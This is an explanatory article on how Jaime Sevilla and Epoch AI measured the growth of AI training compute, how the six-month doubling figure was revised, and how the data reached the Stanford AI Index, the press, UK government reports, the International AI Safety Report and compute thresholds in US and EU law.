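# How Jaime Sevilla's data on AI training compute shaped AI forecasting and policy

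## How the six-month doubling was measured and revised

Jaime Sevilla is an AI researcher and a founder of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development. Much of his work concerns training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in an AI model's final training run. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

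In 2021 Sevilla and other volunteers started collecting figures on machine learning models, mostly from the papers that introduced them. By February 2022 they had enough for a study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which reported that the training compute of the field's milestone models had doubled about every six months since 2010. After the paper's success the group founded Epoch AI (Epoch AI, *Making sense of AI*). Government analysts, forecasters and the Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, now use its data.

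Compute gets this attention partly because it is easy to count. Progress in AI also depends on better algorithms and more data, but algorithmic ideas have no natural unit. Within a given type of model, more compute has tended to improve performance, so growth in compute is a rough proxy for progress.

### Estimating the compute of one model

Many developers never publish a model's training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. Sevilla's group adopted both estimation methods from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez.

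One method counts operations. During training, each example passes forward through the network, which takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every connection. A backward pass, which works out how to adjust each connection, takes about twice as many again. For an ordinary network this gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

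Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For a language model, an "example" here is a token, meaning a word or part of a word.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other.

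OpenAI tried both methods on AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people treat as the start of modern deep learning. Its developers trained it on 1.2 million images, 90 times each, at about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image. Doubling the total, because each step is two operations, and tripling it to include the backward pass gives just under 5×10^17 FLOP. The training ran for five to six days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58×10^12 operations a second. At an assumed utilisation of 33 percent, that also comes to about 5×10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's two figures differ by 7 percent, well within the factor of two or three that it was aiming for.

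The agreement depends on a good guess about utilisation. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's summary of the paper, reports that the researchers often assumed 10 percent and often had to guess the chip from the year of publication. Epoch's documentation now gives 30 to 50 percent as typical of large training runs. Raising the assumed utilisation from 10 to 33 percent more than triples an estimate. If the same error affected every model, it would shift the trend line up or down without changing the growth rate, but an error that varied over the years would distort the growth rate too. For this reason Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, according to *Estimation*, the part of its documentation that covers these methods.

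In 2022 the authors expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two, based on the few models on which they had tried both methods. Some later entries are much less certain. Epoch now labels a record "confident" if it should be right within a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of about 30. OpenAI's GPT-4 is labeled speculative because its estimate rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. When even such reports are missing, Epoch may estimate a model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects test scores, since that would be circular.

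These estimates cover only the final training run. Developers also spend compute on experiments and failed runs, but they seldom report how much. Including it can change which model used more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but probably more in total once experiments are counted, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

### Choosing the models and fitting a line

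The measured growth rate also depends on which models are included. The 2022 paper included only systems that learned from data, came with experimental results and advanced the state of the art. Each system also had to meet at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so Sevilla and his co-authors used their own judgement for those. They collected 123 models, then dropped five that had used unusually little compute for their time, mostly from novel areas such as poker.

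Epoch has since changed these rules. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model now counts as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or comparable historical significance, and Epoch's staff can add others at their discretion. (Epoch's database page still gives the old threshold of 1,000 citations.) A model now also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. This last rule selects models partly on the quantity under study, training compute, which could affect comparisons between new growth rates and old ones. The full database held 3,545 models in June 2026, only 215 of them from before 2010.

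The fitting itself is ordinary statistics. Something that multiplies by the same factor every year makes a straight line when one plots its logarithm against time, so the authors fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute. The slope gives the annual growth factor, and the doubling time follows from it:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(annual growth factor)

Growth of 4x a year means doubling every 6 months, and 5x a year means doubling every 5.2 months. To see how much chance could change the result, the researchers resampled their models 1,000 times, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two and fitting the line again. The intervals in the table below cover the middle 95 percent of the results.

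### What the 2022 paper found

| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The growth before 2010 is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Then growth sped up by a factor of three or four. When the authors put all 98 models since 2010 into one group, they got 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2, and this is the firmest basis for the "six months" that people quote. (The count of 72 in the middle row seems to belong to a slightly different period. In the paper's detailed results, 72 is the number of regular-scale models from 2012 on, and there are 77 from 2010 on. The doubling time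 hardly changes.)

The "large-scale" models in the bottom row were the biggest in the world and used far more compute than other models of their time. They include AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that DeepMind built in 2015, and the language model GPT-3. Their compute doubled every ten months, the slowest growth of any group since 2010. The six-month doubling time in the 2022 paper therefore does not apply to the largest models.

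But the authors wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models". They first picked out the large-scale models by eye, then found a statistical cutoff that reproduced the choice (0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time). They put 16 models in the large-scale group and listed 13 systems, including DALL-E and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably have gone on either side of the line. Lower cutoffs gave doubling times of up to 11.6 months, so the slower growth doesn't depend on the exact threshold, though the authors wrote that it might be noise. If the slowdown was real, they suggested, the causes could include the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building very large computing clusters, limited budgets, and big models that companies had kept to themselves.

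The group also wrote in its summary that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Doubling every six months for twelve years gives a factor of only about 17 million, so the 10 billion figure can't describe the same trend. It seems to come from comparing small models from 2010 with the very largest from 2022.

### Why earlier estimates were so different

In its 2018 post, OpenAI reported a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, based on about 15 systems. A year later it added older systems and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012, which roughly fits the 2022 result. Lyzhov (2021) disputed the post-2012 figure, arguing in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* that the fast trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Lyzhov estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about ten times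 between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021, a doubling time of well over two years. To stay on OpenAI's trend, someone would have needed to train a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

These differences of a few months compound quickly. Over five years, training compute grows by a factor of about 205,000 if it doubles every 3.4 months, 1,024 if every 6 months, and 67 if every 9.9 months, the 2022 figure for large-scale models.

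Sevilla and colleagues found that their data mostly agreed with OpenAI's. Over nearly the same period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, their 31 models gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the difference between the two estimates comes mainly from the years after 2017. They offered two explanations. Either there was a single trend that slowed a little, or OpenAI had combined two groups of models, and the arrival of the large-scale group in late 2015 had made growth look faster than it was in either group. They preferred the second explanation, partly because a single fast trend had failed to predict later growth.

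Two Go programs account for much of the disagreement. GPT-3 used only about 50% more compute than AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo released three years earlier, in 2017. AlphaGo Zero steepens the trend in OpenAI's series, where it appears near the end, and flattens the trend in Lyzhov's, where it appears at the start. It also affected the 2022 paper's estimate for models that had set a new compute record. With AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master included, the paper's text gives a doubling time of about a year after 2015, though the accompanying table gives 8.5 months. Excluding them gives 7.5 months.

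### The 2024 update

By May 2024 Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, compared with 98 in the original paper. In *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, it found that the compute of notable models had grown 4.1x a year (90 percent interval 3.7x to 4.6x). That is a doubling every 5.9 months, close to the six months reported in 2022. The models released since February 2022 were weak evidence on their own, because their growth rate of 4.4x a year had an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

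The estimate for the largest models changed more, partly because Epoch changed the definition. It dropped the standard-deviation rule and defined a "frontier" model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Under this definition, frontier models had grown 5.3x a year since 2010, while the old rule would have given 3.7x on the same data. Over five years, those rates compound to about 4,200x and 700x. The new rule is easier to defend because it needs no cutoff chosen by eye, and Epoch showed that using the top 5 or top 20 instead barely changes the result. Still, the 2022 figure for large-scale models and the 2024 figure for frontier models describe two different groups.

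The 5.3x is also an average over a period in which growth slowed. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already found the slowdown in Epoch's data. Lohn kept only the models that used at least 10 percent as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared a straight line with one that bends once. The statistical score in favour of the bent line was 32, and Lohn treats anything from 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Epoch's update found a similar result using its own definition, and put growth after about 2018 at 4.2x a year (3.6x to 4.9x).

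That figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3x a year, a doubling every 7 months instead of every 5.8. Epoch excludes them on the grounds that most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which makes them poor examples of modern machine learning. This seems reasonable if the purpose is to track language models, but it is a judgement that raises the estimate.

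Lohn and Epoch also explained the slowdown differently. Lohn attributed it to rising costs and diminishing returns, and thought companies were becoming reluctant to spend more. Epoch tentatively suggested that it was a one-off. In its account, experiments before 2018 had been small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Spending since then fits Epoch's account better. Training costs are growing 3.5x a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026.

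Training compute for notable language models had grown 9.5x a year since June 2017, but much of that growth was catching up from a low start. After the largest language models reached the overall frontier in about mid-2020, compute for the top ten grew 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Epoch recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary for both notable and frontier models, but noted that the frontier figure was sensitive to choices such as excluding AlphaGo.

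### Three growth rates in late 2026

Epoch now publishes several growth rates with similar names, and they measure different things.

The direct successor to the 2022 figure is the growth rate of training compute for frontier language models. In November 2026 the dashboard showed it as 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. The trend follows the top five language models, although the database defines a frontier model as one of the top ten, so the meaning of "frontier" has again changed slightly.

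Total computing capacity is the combined power of the world's AI chips, for all uses. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. An entry of 9 January 2026 in Epoch's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity was doubling every 7 months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the analysis, gives growth of 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Capacity can grow more slowly than training compute because capacity is a speed, while training compute is speed multiplied by time, and training runs have been getting longer. Epoch estimates that, from 2018, their duration grew about 1.5x a year, the number of chips 1.7x and the speed of each chip 1.4x.

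The capacity sold each quarter, which counts only new chips, has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. Epoch AI notes that the rate was roughly 6x in 2023, during the rush for chips that followed ChatGPT.

The two capacity figures are more closely related than their labels suggest. Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that Epoch got the 3.3x figure by fitting a trend to quarterly sales since 2022. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the accumulated total grows at that rate too, but this method works less well after a surge like that of 2023. A later entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, dated 18 November 2026, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year, equivalent to doubling every 8.7 months, so the 7-month figure is already out of date for the most recent year. Quarterly sales may have slowed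 further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Epoch thinks it may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

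## The Stanford AI Index and the press

Many readers find Epoch's data in the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Journalists often quote the Index without naming Epoch, so tracing a number to its source can take some work.

### Growth rates in successive editions

The Index covered training compute before Epoch existed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2019 Report* (2019) reported that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, the figure OpenAI had published. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) came out in March 2022, a month after the paper by Sevilla and his co-authors. Its research chapter covered publications, patents, conferences and software but had no section on models or compute, and its list of data providers did not include Sevilla's group.

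Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) introduced Epoch as "a collective of researchers" and used its database to chart machine learning systems then labelled "significant", along with their parameters and training compute. The Index's research chapter did not cover this subject in 2022 and now opens with it, which is probably the clearest effect the data has had on the Index.

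The 2023 Index and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) showed the compute data without a doubling time and described the growth only as exponential. The 2024 edition put AlexNet at 470 petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is 10^15 FLOP), which matches the estimates of just under 5×10^17 FLOP described earlier, and Google's Gemini Ultra at 50 billion petaFLOP. Those two figures imply a doubling about every five months over eleven years, though an estimate from two hand-picked models is less reliable than a fitted trend. The definitions were also shaky. Training compute is a total rather than a rate, but Stanford HAI defined FLOP in 2023 as a measure of a device's performance and wrote in 2024 of models with a "higher FLOP rate".

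Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a summary for policymakers, again gave a doubling time, stating that the training compute of notable models was doubling "approximately every five months". That equals growth of 5.3x a year. In May 2024 Epoch had estimated growth of 4.1x a year for notable models, a doubling every 5.9 months, and 5.3x a year for frontier models since 2010. Stanford HAI gave no starting year or interval, so it is unclear whether the five-month figure came from newer data or from the frontier trend.

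The table sets these growth rates beside the model counts. Each edition from 2023 on counts the models of the year before.

| Edition | Growth rate for training compute | US models | Chinese models | Share from industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Doubling every 3.4 months | – | – | – |
| 2023 | None | 16 | 3 | 84% |
| 2024 | None | 61 | 15 | 60% (as given in 2025) |
| 2025 | Doubling about every 5 months | 40 | 15 | 90% |
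| 2026, first version | None | 50 | 30 | 91.6% |
| 2026, revised | None | 59 | 35 | 91.2% |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) again omitted the doubling time. Its section on training compute describes a rise of "several orders of magnitude", and the growth rate given nearby, 3.3x a year since 2022, is Epoch's estimate for total computing capacity. The body of the chapter labels this figure correctly, but the overview calls it growth in "the computing power behind these models" just after a sentence about notable models, so a reader could easily mistake it for growth in training compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown faster, at about 5x a year.

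The accompanying chart doesn't show 3.3x growth either. It rises from 0.05 million H100-equivalents in early 2022 to 17.07 million in late 2025, or about 4.7x a year. This rate is probably higher because the chart shows cumulative sales since 2022, which start near zero, whereas Epoch fitted its 3.3x to quarterly sales. The coverage also expands in 2024, when data for other chip designers joins the data for Nvidia and Google, which starts in 2022.

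### Counting models by country

By 2026 at least 20 charts in the Index's research chapter credited Epoch. They cover the number of notable models, their parameters, training data, training time and compute, the chips used to train them, and the electricity training needs. The Index also repeats some of Epoch's forecasts. In 2024 it reported that developers might use up the stock of high-quality language data that year. In 2026 it cited an Epoch projection that put the date between 2026 and 2032.

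The counts of notable models are the figures most often used to compare countries. In the first version of the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI listed 50 American models for 2025, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean. It also warned that Epoch picks the models by hand and that the dataset is "not a census of all AI models".

The first version took its 2025 figures from a copy of Epoch's database dated 12 February 2026. A revised version, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), used a copy from 22 April and lists 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 8 South Korean for the same year. The total rose by 7, from 95 to 102, while the American count rose by 9, so part of the change must come from how models were matched to countries.

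Counts for earlier years have changed much more. Stanford HAI's 2025 summary showed 61 notable models for 2024, but a chart in the 2026 edition shows 98 for the same year. The count for 2022 rose from 38 in the 2023 edition to 91. Epoch keeps adding older models and has changed its selection rules, and either could explain the increase. Either way, the difference between two editions' counts mostly reflects changes in the database. Both versions of the 2026 edition state that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024. A chart in the first version supports this, with the count falling from 98 to 95. The same chart in Stanford HAI's revision contradicts it, with the count rising from 98 to 102.

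Even within one edition, the counts are a poor way to compare countries. A model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there, so a joint American and Chinese model counts for both. A small model counts as much as a very large one. OpenAI alone released 19 of the models counted for 2025, so the American total depends a good deal on how often one company releases a new version. The European Union and the United Kingdom had 25 models for 2023 in the 2024 edition, while Europe had 3 for 2024 in the next one. European labs may have fallen behind, but a drop of that size in one year is probably due in part to how the models were counted.

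### The share from industry

Companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 models in the first version of the 2026 edition, and universities on their own produced one. Industry clearly dominates, and the cost of training is an obvious reason, but the selection rules probably inflate its share in recent years. A model can qualify by reaching a million users, which a company's chatbot can do within weeks, or by collecting enough citations, which may take an academic paper years. It can also qualify through a $1 million training run, which few university labs can afford.

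Epoch's priorities may push the share up further. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) describes a plan to keep the database current on the top AI organizations in the coming year, "with less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". That makes sense for tracking the frontier, but the database will pick up fewer university models, which makes it less useful for measuring how much universities contribute. The share has also fluctuated, from 84 percent for 2022 as first counted to 60 percent for 2023 and 90 percent for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the steady rise over a decade that Stanford HAI described in 2026.

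### What developers no longer disclose

According to the 2026 edition, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers have stopped publishing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and only 4 with open-source code. *Research and Development* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary page for the chapter, adds that training compute "can be estimated independently" and has continued to rise.

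That is true, but good estimates depend on the missing details. Without them, Epoch has to rely on secondhand reports or a model's test scores. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train and gets the same score with less compute, an estimate based on that score will be too high, and the trend will seem to continue when it has slowed.

Reported parameter counts in the Index have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI thinks understates the real growth because the leading labs no longer report theirs. The compute chart has no such plateau, partly because Epoch fills the gaps with estimates. As a result, the most recent part of the compute trend, which matters most for forecasting, contains many of the least certain figures. American models appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, but Stanford HAI wrote that the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated"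 because American developers had not reported their compute.

### Training costs

Stanford HAI made its own estimates of training costs in 2023, including $2.1 million for DeepMind's Chinchilla and $2.3 million for the open model BLOOM. It worked with Epoch on the estimates for the 2024 edition of the AI Index. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues later explained the method in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). They multiplied the hours of chip time in a model's final training run by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider.

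Most large developers own their chips, though, so the rental price tends to overstate what they spent. When the researchers added up electricity and the depreciation of purchased hardware, their estimates were about half as high on average. The growth rate since 2016 was similar, at 2.4x a year by this method and 2.6x by the rental method. Neither method includes salaries. For four models they studied in more detail, Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the full cost of development.

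According to the acknowledgements in the full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), two of its five authors worked on the AI Index, and the Index funded the study with a grant. The Index also commissioned some of Epoch's short data analyses in 2025. The Index and Epoch therefore cannot serve as independent checks on each other, although these ties do not make the numbers wrong, and a figure that appears in both usually comes from one source.

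### How the numbers fared in the press

Lazzaro (2024), in *U.S. tech companies dominate the generative AI boom*, a Fortune newsletter of 18 April 2024, reported that Gemini Ultra had cost an estimated $191 million to train and GPT-4 $78 million. Lazzaro made clear that these were estimates of compute costs, but credited only the Stanford report and did not mention that they were based on rental prices. The comparison showing that this method gives estimates about twice as high was not published until June, so readers in April could not easily have known this. Lazzaro also counted 62 notable models from the United States, while the Index's chart shows 61.

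In its coverage of the 2023 edition, the magazine IEEE Spectrum correctly reported 32 models from industry and 3 from academia. It wrongly attributed the figures to "data collected by HAI", though the chart credits Epoch.

A more serious mistake appeared on 19 April 2026 in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The article gives the correct counts for 2025, 50 American models and 30 Chinese, but adds that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before while America's had grown more modestly. The 15 comes from the 2025 edition, and the American figure of 40 seems to come from there too. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that releases had fallen in every major region and warned in a footnote on the same page that the counts might not match those in the previous report. The Next Web mistook additions to a database for a surge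 in Chinese releases, and it also left out the warning about manual curation.

The same habit turns up outside the press. A page from Fudan University in Shanghai cites 61 American models to 15 Chinese for 2023, and 40 to 15 for 2024, as a sign that the gap between the two countries has narrowed. It calls them "top-tier" models, a stronger claim than "notable", since a model can qualify as notable just by having many users. But Stanford HAI encouraged this reading when it wrote, among the Index's main findings for 2026, that the United States "still produces more top-tier AI models".

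The Fortune newsletter and the Next Web article took their numbers from Epoch's list of models and its cost estimates. Neither gives a growth rate for training compute, not even the six-month doubling that first made the group known.

### Epoch's own account of its reach

In its impact report, Epoch AI counted 107 "notable mentions in media & reports" during 2025, twice as many as in 2024, and 987,000 active users of its website. It did not define "notable". Its few examples include the Financial Times article "Inside the relentless race for AI capacity" of 31 July 2025 and an International Energy Agency report on energy and AI, but the titles do not show which figures the writers used or how much depended on them. The count could also be too low, because it may leave out articles like IEEE Spectrum's, which use Epoch's data but credit Stanford.

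The report also quotes people who answered a survey that Epoch sent to "key stakeholders who benefit from our work". Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford HAI, wrote that colleagues at the AI Index use Epoch's material extensively. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center had relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report on Germany's compute strategy, and that report then informed conversations with senior policymakers. Luke Muehlhauser of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving wrote that numbers from Epoch's reports often go into an analysis of AI timelines that informs which grants to make.

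These accounts are credible, since the people quoted had no obvious need to exaggerate their use of the data. But Epoch chose whom to ask and which answers to print, so people who found the data unhelpful were unlikely to appear. Several answers concern Epoch's newer products, such as its index of model capabilities, and have little to do with training compute. None of the people quoted named a decision that would have gone differently without the data.

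## Government reports and compute thresholds in law

Official documents are a better place than the press to look for decisions that depended on Epoch's data, because officials usually cite a source for each figure. Governments have used the data in reports on the future of AI. The United States and the European Union have also included training compute thresholds in their rules.

### The UK's evidence annex

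On 17 July 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), a plan to expand the country's computing capacity. DSIT published the evidence behind the plan on the same day in its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025).

Much of the annex's account of recent trends comes from Epoch. The annex's executive summary opens with the number of new models above 10^23 FLOP, which rose from 30 in 2022 to 165 in 2024. DSIT also used Epoch's data for the growth of training datasets (3.7x a year since 2010), training costs (2.6x a year since 2016) and chip performance (31 percent a year). DSIT added that chip performance doubles roughly every 2.2 years, but growth of 31 percent a year means doubling every 2.6 years.

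The best-known claim in the same paragraph has a different source. DSIT wrote that the compute used in state-of-the-art training runs "has been rising seven times faster than Moore's Law". The endnote cites *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising* (2019), an article in MIT Technology Review. The article took OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and compared it with the two years of Moore's law. Doing the same with the six months that Sevilla's group found gives a much lower number:

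24 months ÷ 3.4 months ≈ 7

24 months ÷ 6 months = 4

Epoch's latest figure for frontier language models, a doubling every 5.2 months, gives 4.6. So DSIT used data that ended in 2018 to describe the present, although it took its figure for training costs from Epoch's dashboard, which also tracks training compute. The mistake may have come from how the department gathered its evidence. Staff put their research questions to four software tools, including Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and merged the answers.

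DSIT issued a corrected annex on 20 April 2026. According to its notice of the changes, *Compute Evidence Annex: changes corrected* (2026), the new material concerns only the environmental estimates. The original annex put emissions from UK AI compute at no more than 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, while the new version gives 34 to 123 million tonnes over ten years. The corrected annex keeps the "seven times" claim and the figure of 2.2 years.

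The outdated figure probably did little harm, because the policy is based on separate projections by the consultancy McKinsey. To estimate the demand for training, McKinsey extrapolated the growth of training costs and converted those costs into gigawatts of power. The projections also draw on Epoch's data. DSIT's endnotes list Epoch among ten sources for McKinsey's estimate of public-sector demand, along with Nvidia's specification sheets and *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

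That estimate is the annex's closest link between Epoch's data and a decision. It projects that the public sector will need up to 0.2 gigawatts by 2030, about 20 times the capacity of the country's two flagship public supercomputers. DSIT wrote that this surge "underpins" its target of expanding the AI Research Resource, its computing service for researchers, twentyfold. But the endnote doesn't match sources to numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the target would have been different without Epoch. DSIT also called the projections preliminary. Its headline shortfall of 5 gigawatts by 2030 assumes high demand, while the case McKinsey expected gives 3 gigawatts.

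### The International AI Safety Report

DSIT also publishes the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI for policymakers. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the latest edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The 2025 and 2026 reports both relied on Epoch's figures for the growth of training compute.

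In the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues put the growth rate of training compute at 4x a year, or a doubling about every six months. They wrote that if this continued, developers would be training models with roughly 100 times the compute of 2023's largest by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. They called this "likely feasible" but "not guaranteed".

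The full report illustrated the six-month doubling with a ten-billion-fold rise between 2010 and 2023, a figure with the same flaw as the 10 billion in the 2022 summary from Sevilla's group. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already used the figure, comparing the average notable model of 2010, at about 10^15 FLOP, with Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a publicly reported compute budget, at 10^25 FLOP.

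The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), raised the estimated growth rate of training compute to about 5x a year for the most compute-intensive models, citing Epoch's dashboard and its 2024 update, which had recommended "4-5x". That rate is a fair reading of the sources, but the report's projections from it are inconsistent. In the chapter's key points, training compute "could grow 125-fold by 2030", while a few pages later the figure is roughly 3,000 times. The first figure matches three years of growth at 5x (5^3 = 125) and the second matches five years (5^5 = 3,125), but neither passage gives a starting year. If the five-year calculation is right, a minister who reads only the key points will see a number about 25 times too low.

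The technical supplement repeats a third figure from the previous edition, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 by 2030. That roughly fits seven years of growth at the old rate of 4x a year. At the new rate of 5x, seven years would give about 78,000 times, which is much closer to the limit of 100,000 times GPT-4 that the same passage gives for chip production.

Bengio and colleagues make every projection conditional on the trend continuing, and describe the growth as technically feasible rather than expected. They note that the largest training runs already cost around $500 million in compute, and that the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut their spending, which would slow the 5x growth substantially. They also distinguish growth in compute from growth in ability, because the link between the two is an observed pattern that may not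 hold at larger scales.

In the 2025 edition, the caption of the compute chart gave a margin of error: a factor of two for most estimates, and a factor of five for newer models like GPT-4 whose developers had not disclosed their compute. (Epoch's own label for GPT-4 allows a factor of about 30.) The 2026 caption gives no margin of error, even though developers now disclose less.

The report also contains four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. They range from a stall in progress to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive tasks. The OECD's analysts cite Epoch's study of the limits to scaling in two of them. They use it as evidence that compute can keep growing until 2030 in the scenario where progress continues, and as a source on the bottlenecks in hardware, data and energy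 that might stop that growth in the one where progress slows. This seems a sensible way to use a study with such wide error bars, but it also means the study did little to show which scenario was more likely.

Governments should be wary of treating all this as independent confirmation, because Epoch both measured the trend and wrote the main study showing that it could physically continue. Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also helped write both full editions.

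### Where the legal thresholds came from

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A company training a model above it had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights (its learned parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

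The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The American threshold was 10^26 FLOP, which in practice was not much more lenient. If the training compute of the largest models grows by 4x to 5x a year, it rises tenfold in 17 to 20 months.

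Online wikis sometimes credit Epoch's data with setting these two numbers, but showing this would take a drafting document or a statement from an official involved. The timing fits, since the 2022 paper came out 20 months before the executive order. The size of the numbers fits too. Inflection-2 used 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and Epoch put Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, at 5×10^25. The EU threshold was therefore close to the frontier and the American one was just above it, as one would expect if officials had consulted a list like Epoch's. But they could have learned the same thing from developers or picked a round number. They also couldn't have derived a threshold from a growth rate alone, because someone has to judge how large a model must be before it deserves scrutiny.

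*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an influential paper on compute policy, plotted Epoch's data in a discussion of why compute matters. It doesn't fill the gap, because it came out in February 2024, after the executive order and after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. It also applied the six-month doubling time to "the largest AI models", for which the 2022 paper had found ten months. That turned out to be about right, since Epoch's later update put the doubling time for the largest models close to six months.

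Epoch's influence on policy advice is easier to document. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also wrote a detailed defence of thresholds with Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend that regulators measure training compute with a method Sevilla's group had described, and they use the group's estimate of compute growth throughout.

EU lawmakers defined training compute more broadly than Epoch does. Epoch's figures generally cover one training run. Under a recital of the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble), the total also includes compute used to generate synthetic data and for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. A model listed just under 10^25 FLOP in Epoch's database could therefore exceed the Act's threshold. Heim and Koessler objected to the broader definition partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to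 the total, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. That argument has weakened since 2024, as developers rely more on training after the main run.

### How many models the thresholds catch

Epoch's data is more clearly useful once a threshold exists, because regulators need to know how many models to prepare for. Two forecasts from the spring of 2025 estimated that number.

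In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning started from the total compute available for AI, which they assumed would grow 4.1x a year. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3x they found in Epoch's data and the 3.4x in another forecast. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, a choice they described as subjective. They then assigned 40 percent of the compute to training models for public release, falling to 30 percent from 2027, and divided this among large and small models in the proportions that Epoch's data showed for 2017 to 2023. Training compute is very concentrated, with about 90 percent of it in 2023 going into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

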